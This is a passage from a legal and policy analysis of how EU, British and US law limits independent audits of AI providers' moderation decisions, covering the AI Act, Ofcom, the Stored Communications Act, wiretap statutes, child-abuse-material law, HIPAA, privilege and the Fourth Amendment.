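Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Article 91 lets it request the technical documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

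Neither article mentions users' conversations. API access lets experts send their own test prompts, but it doesn't let them measure errors in live traffic. "Additional information" could include a sample of real moderation decisions if the Commission showed that it needed one, for example to check a developer's claim that a classifier keeps the risk of biological weapons acceptably low.

The GDPR would still apply, so the developer could insist on redaction or offer totals from an enclave instead. The Commission would have to follow the regulation at issue in EDPS v SRB when handling the data. The Commission would also have less reason to ask about wrong denials, because the Act's strictest duties for these models concern *systemic risks*, such as large-scale harm to public safety, and a wrongly blocked question about medication is unlikely to qualify.

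### What can Ofcom demand in Britain?

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has the powers closest to those an independent moderation auditor would need. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require a company to provide or generate any information Ofcom needs for its online safety work. It can also require the company to run a test and let Ofcom watch the results remotely. When a company answers such a demand, its basis for processing personal data under British data protection law is a legal obligation, so it doesn't need to rely on legitimate interests.

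Ofcom can also commission a report from a *skilled person*, an outside expert whom it appoints or approves. The company must pay for the report and give the expert any help they reasonably need. Ofcom could ask the expert to draw a random sample of decisions, have reviewers label them, and estimate both error rates. The expert would answer to the regulator, unlike an auditor hired by the company. Under the Act, services must consider freedom of expression when they design their safety measures, so the report could examine wrong denials as well as wrong allowances.

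Ofcom must use these powers proportionately and can't demand legally privileged material, so a sample might leave out many law firms' conversations. Its work concerns illegal content and harm to children, along with some duties for the largest services. That work usually wouldn't cover a provider's decision to block lawful vulnerability research under its own cybersecurity policy.

The Act also covers only some chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content. A standalone chatbot that does neither isn't covered, even if the risk is similar. When Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Crime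 and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to close this gap, and the government is consulting until January 26, 2027 on how to use it. It plans to put the new rules before Parliament later that year. Companies that break them could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Auditing decisions about child abuse material

For images of child sexual abuse, criminal law is a bigger obstacle than privacy law. In Britain, possessing such an image is an offence, and English courts have treated knowingly opening one on a computer as "making" it. People who need to open such images to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence, but it doesn't obviously cover an auditor estimating an error rate. An auditor who opened a random sample of blocked uploads could therefore commit a crime.

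The same problem had kept developers from testing whether their models would produce such images. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run those tests. Authorised testers could measure how often a model produces illegal images in response to test prompts, but the proposal did not address reading users' uploads.

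An auditor should therefore never receive these images. For known material, software can compare hashes without displaying anything. For new material, an organisation that already reviews such images lawfully could label the sample and give the auditor only the counts. The escrow software would have to remove suspected images before the reviewers opened any records, and the auditor should report how many the software removed.

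### Which rule is the biggest obstacle for each method?

| Method | Biggest obstacle | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Limits on keeping data, because the provider needs the input to make a proof | Make the proofs, or draw the sample, before the input is due for deletion |
| Secure enclaves | Purpose limitation, because software that re-checks a prompt is using it for something new | Include the audit in privacy notices and business contracts |
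| Sampled disclosure from escrow | Article 9, because people would read sensitive prompts without the users' consent | A national law that permits statistical work on sensitive data |
| Trusted-auditor access | Data minimisation, because broad access exposes far more than the audit needs | Let the auditor choose the sample, but open only those records |

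## What does United States law allow?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Auditors instead face several narrower federal and state laws written for such things as telephone calls, email and hospital records. The legal obstacles therefore depend on who sent the message, when the auditor's software reads it, and whether the auditor works for the government.

### Can a provider show conversations to an auditor?

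The federal Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 is the main obstacle to letting people read a sample of user inputs. Its disclosure rule (18 U.S.C. § 2702) forbids companies that offer certain communication and computing services to the public from knowingly revealing the contents of customers' communications. A person can sue for at least $1,000 if a company discloses their messages, although some courts first require proof of actual harm.

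The Act places fewer limits on sharing other records, so a company may give a private auditor the time of a message and the account that sent it. Moderation logs are a harder case because the Act defines contents to include any information about a message's substance. A log entry that reads "denied, classifier version 12" is probably safe to share, but "denied, biological weapons" might not be.

Two of the Act's exceptions could help an auditor. The first allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient. For storage and processing services, the subscriber can also consent, so a hospital that pays for API access could agree on behalf of its staff. The second allows disclosures that are necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. A provider could probably use it to show a security firm the conversations of someone who used stolen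 credentials. The provider would struggle to argue that disclosing 900 randomly chosen denials is necessary, since it already runs the service without doing so.

Whether the Act covers AI providers is unsettled. Lawfare explains that it applies to electronic communication services, such as email, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies provide at least one of these services and that the Act protects both prompts and responses as contents. For over 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no person is on the other end. Pfefferkorn also points to a federal warrant for ChatGPT records that cited the SCA, but concedes that the agent may have copied the wording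 from a standard form. Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories.

The comparison with websites could also help auditors. In a 2001 case about the advertising company DoubleClick, a federal court held that websites were parties to their visitors' communications and could consent to DoubleClick's access. An AI provider might similarly argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt and can consent to an audit. The argument is weaker when the user writes to another company's chatbot that calls the provider's model through an API.

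A California ruling could take some providers outside the Stored Communications Act (SCA). Adrian Pina, who was charged with murdering his brother, wanted his brother's social media messages for his defence. The California Court of Appeal held in 2024 that the SCA did not cover Snap and Meta because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. The digital rights group EFF and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) both urged it to reverse the ruling. The Chamber was worried about the burden of disclosure demands on businesses.

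Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, the Act would probably no longer protect consumer chats that a provider uses for training, but it would probably still protect business conversations that the provider may use only to answer the customer. An auditor would then face the most legal difficulty in reviewing conversations from customers who had negotiated the strongest privacy terms.

The safest solution is to get users' consent through the provider's terms, provided the terms specifically mention outside auditors. A court can also order disclosure, as one did with the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but a voluntary audit involves no lawsuit, so the auditor can't request an order. Running the auditor's program in an enclave and releasing only totals would reduce the risk further, because the provider could argue that it had revealed no contents.

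### When is an auditor's software a wiretap?

Wiretap laws mainly cover messages in transit, so they matter most when an auditor's software runs alongside the service and reads requests as they arrive. According to LexBlog, the federal Wiretap Act allows a communications provider to intercept messages in the ordinary course of its business, and allows anyone to do so with the consent of one party, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort.

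In *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, Farley and Saladrigas (2026) describe how a court applied the first exception to AI. A caller sued RingCentral, whose telephone service transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics as they happened. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim because the analysis was essential to what RingCentral sold. A provider's own safety classifier looks similar. An outside auditor's program is less essential, but the provider is normally a party to the conversation and can consent to the program's use.

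California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter because it requires everyone's consent. People can sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving harm (Privacy World, 2025). If an auditor's software read 30,000 allowed requests without consent, and 3,000 of them came from different people in California, the minimum damages could be $15 million.

A party can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, so these cases depend on whether a vendor is merely the party's tool. Courts disagree on the test. Under the *extension* test, a vendor can be like a tape recorder that the party operates (Wilson Sonsini, 2025), but it becomes an eavesdropper if it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the *capability* test, a vendor is an eavesdropper if it could use the conversation that way, even if it never does.

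Vendors lost several early rulings under the capability test in 2025:

- In February, a court let callers sue Google over software that helps call-centre staff. According to Goodwin (2025), it rejected Google's arguments that it only supplied a tool and had not trained its AI on the calls.
- In August, another court allowed a claim against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant took telephone orders for Domino's.
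- In November, a third allowed a claim against Invoca, whose software analyses customer calls and produces searchable transcripts.

These rulings decided only that the cases could continue, not that the companies had broken the law.

An independent auditor would have difficulty passing either test. Its job is to reach and publish its own conclusions, which looks like an independent purpose. An auditor that acted only as the provider's tool would be safer in court but less credible to the public. An enclave would help under the capability test if its program could release only agreed totals, though a court might still object to the audit itself.

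Checking stored records after the model has answered is legally safer than reading inputs in transit. Mayer Brown (2025) describes *Torres*, a case in which a vendor recorded what people typed into an online form and kept encrypted replays. Only certain employees could view them, for troubleshooting. The judge ruled for the defendants because the vendor had not read the contents in transit. An auditor who opens an escrowed sample weeks later has a similar defence.

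Federal courts may also dismiss cases in which nobody suffered a real injury. In *Popa*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim about software that tracked a shopper on a pet supplies website. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that this ruling threatens the capability test, because the court found no real injury in routine tracking that collected nothing "embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private". The ruling wouldn't help much if a company were sued over AI conversations, because they often contain such information and state courts don't have to follow the federal rule on injury.

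### Why can't auditors review images of child sexual abuse?

Knowingly possessing child sexual abuse images is a federal crime. Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) explains that this includes AI-generated images that look like a real child, even if no such child exists. The law provides a defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This defence might protect a reviewer who came across an image by accident, but not an auditor who deliberately collected 900 blocked uploads.

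Section 2258A of title 18 requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The provider must then preserve the contents of the report for a year. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The section doesn't require providers to search for the material, but they can't simply delete it once they know about it. Zero data retention therefore has an exception for these images.

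The section applies only to electronic communication and remote computing services, the two categories the SCA covers. An AI company that accepts the reporting duty will therefore find it harder to argue that the SCA doesn't apply to it.

The SCA lets providers send the material to NCMEC, so one outside organisation can already examine some of their decisions. NCMEC could count how many reported images were illegal and give an auditor the total, which would show the precision of the reports. It couldn't measure recall, because it never receives the images that a classifier missed.

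Mistaken reports can do serious harm. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. Police found he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore his accounts. An outside auditor looking for similar mistakes would need to open blocked images without knowing which were illegal.

The same law makes it hard to test models. Tech Policy Press reports that Arkansas exempts such testing from its possession law, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal law. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states for a legal "safe harbor" for prevention work done in good faith. A Senate bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* would protect companies that follow new guidelines for removing child sexual abuse images from training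 data. In May 2026, the Senate passed a narrower bill that would limit the liability of companies that store the material for police, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). Neither bill seems meant to protect auditors who measure a provider's error rate.

Auditors can still check much of the system without the images. They can compare hashes of known images, and they can have reviewers read text conversations in which someone seeks to exploit a child, because the possession rules cover visual material. But no outsider can check a classifier's decisions about new images unless Congress authorises it.

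### Medical records and legal advice

HIPAA, the health privacy law, doesn't cover a person who asks a consumer chatbot about their own test results. State laws fill part of this gap. For example, Washington's My Health My Data Act requires separate consent before a company shares consumer health data for purposes beyond the service the person requested.

A provider that handles patient information for a hospital may use it only as HIPAA and its business associate agreement with the hospital allow. That agreement can let the provider disclose the information for its own "proper management and administration" if the recipient promises to keep it confidential. A provider could argue that an audit of its classifier qualifies, but getting the hospital's written permission first would be safer.

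The provider could also *de-identify* the records, after which HIPAA no longer applies to them. Either an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the provider removes 18 kinds of identifiers, such as names, telephone numbers and exact dates. If a prompt mentions a 93-year-old in Burlington, Vermont, who entered hospital on March 14 with botulism, the provider would change this to a patient aged 90 or over in Vermont who entered hospital with botulism in 2026. A reviewer could still judge the biology classifier's decision. However, the United States has only a few hundred cases of botulism a year, so someone might still recognise the patient. Removing the identifiers isn't enough if the provider knows that the remaining details could identify the person.

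An auditor should also be careful with consent records. Farley and Saladrigas describe two lawsuits in which patients allege that AI tools recorded medical visits without permission and produced notes falsely stating that the patients had agreed.

Showing legal advice to an outsider can end its legal protection. *Attorney-client privilege* keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of court, and the *work product* rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Two rulings from 2026 show that courts have not settled how these protections apply to AI. In February, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to protect a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude, partly because the service's terms allowed disclosure to third parties. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026) warned that the decision could affect anyone using AI to think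 through legal trouble. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes the other case, in which a judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI because the user's records were work product.

A law firm that let an auditor read its conversations would risk giving up its clients' privilege. Most federal appeals courts also don't let a client show privileged material to the government while keeping it from everyone else. The audit should therefore leave out these conversations, or have the firm's own lawyers label them, and report how many denials this affected.

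### What if the provider promised not to share?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about privacy, even when no other law forbids the disclosure. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of giving advertisers health data it had promised to keep private. A provider that promises no outsider will read prompts can't make an unannounced exception for an auditor, even though an audit has a better purpose than advertising.

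Changing the terms works best for future conversations. Since a 2004 case, the FTC has taken the position that a company needs customers' active consent before it applies a major change in its terms to data it has already collected. Customers can also sue. Farley and Saladrigas mention a lawsuit against the design company Figma, which allegedly changed its terms and then used customers' work to train AI by default.

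Users can sue more easily over a privacy promise if it is specific. In a case by WhatsApp users against Meta, Law360's *WhatsApp Users Fight Uphill To Keep Calif. Privacy Suit Intact* reports that the judge seemed ready to dismiss some claims because allegations of fraud need specific details. A provider that secretly kept prompts for an audit would have broken the promise "We delete all prompts after processing," but it would be harder to show that it had broken "We respect your privacy."

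### What changes when the auditor is the government?

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and courts usually require a warrant for private messages. In *Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court applied this rule to email stored by a provider. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI similarly requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" before it gives users' content to law enforcement. A panel summarised by Perkins Coie warned that users might have less protection if their chats pass through other companies' plug-ins.

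Warrants don't suit audits because the government must show probable cause to believe that particular records contain evidence of a crime, while an auditor chooses records at random, without suspecting anyone. Courts do allow some searches without suspicion for purposes other than ordinary policing, such as testing railway workers for drugs after accidents. A government auditor could argue that measuring a classifier's error rate is a similar purpose. But the railway workers had chosen jobs in a heavily regulated industry, whereas most people whose prompts an auditor might read have only asked a chatbot a question.

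The SCA also generally bars a provider from giving a government agency account details and message times without the customer's consent or legal process, even if the provider could voluntarily give them to a private auditor. This restriction shouldn't apply to totals that don't relate to any particular customer.

The District of Columbia has obtained moderation records from Meta. It subpoenaed the company for information about Facebook posts that had broken Meta's rules on vaccine misinformation, and the D.C. Court of Appeals (2023) upheld the subpoena. The case covered posts that users had made public, so it doesn't support a government demand for private chats.

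A flag from an automated classifier doesn't allow the government to read the flagged content without a warrant, at least in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit. In *Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images and reported them without any employee opening them. The court held that police needed a warrant to open the files. Appeals courts elsewhere have ruled differently in similar cases. In the Ninth Circuit, a government evaluator who opened a conversation that only a classifier had scanned could face the same objection.

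The Fourth Amendment also covers private parties who search on the government's behalf, so hiring a private company doesn't necessarily avoid it. Companies that investigate for their own reasons are usually private actors, and the Ninth Circuit ruled this way about Yahoo and Facebook in Carsten Rosenow's criminal case. Rosenow later sued both companies for giving his messages to federal agencies, and the Southern District of California (2025) recounts dismissing an earlier version of that lawsuit. A government order to audit could change the result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If officials also required those auditors to read users' conversations, a court might treat them as government agents.

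### The proposed SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations instead.

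Evaluators who wrote their own test prompts would avoid the privacy problems above, but they couldn't measure errors in live traffic, and neither could experts with API access under the EU's AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, but they don't mention reading customers' conversations. Like the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, the proposal is mainly about preventing severe harm.

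Congress could add a right to sample moderation decisions and create an exception to the Stored Communications Act for it. It couldn't create an exception to the Fourth Amendment, so it would be safer to have private reviewers label the sample with users' consent and give government evaluators only the totals. Even if the draft bill passes, most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. The bill would let states adopt stronger rules, so a state could require these audits sooner, within the limits of federal law.

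### Which American rule matters most for each method?

| Method | Biggest obstacle | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Promises to delete inputs, which prevent the provider from making a proof later | Make the proof before deletion, or change the terms first |
| Secure enclaves | California's wiretap law, if the auditor's program reads messages as they arrive | Get users' consent, or check stored records instead |
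| Sampled disclosure from escrow | The Stored Communications Act, because people outside the provider would read contents | Get consent that names outside auditors, and remove suspected abuse images first |
| Trusted-auditor access | The Stored Communications Act for private auditors and the Fourth Amendment for government ones | Let private auditors read only records covered by consent, and give the government totals |
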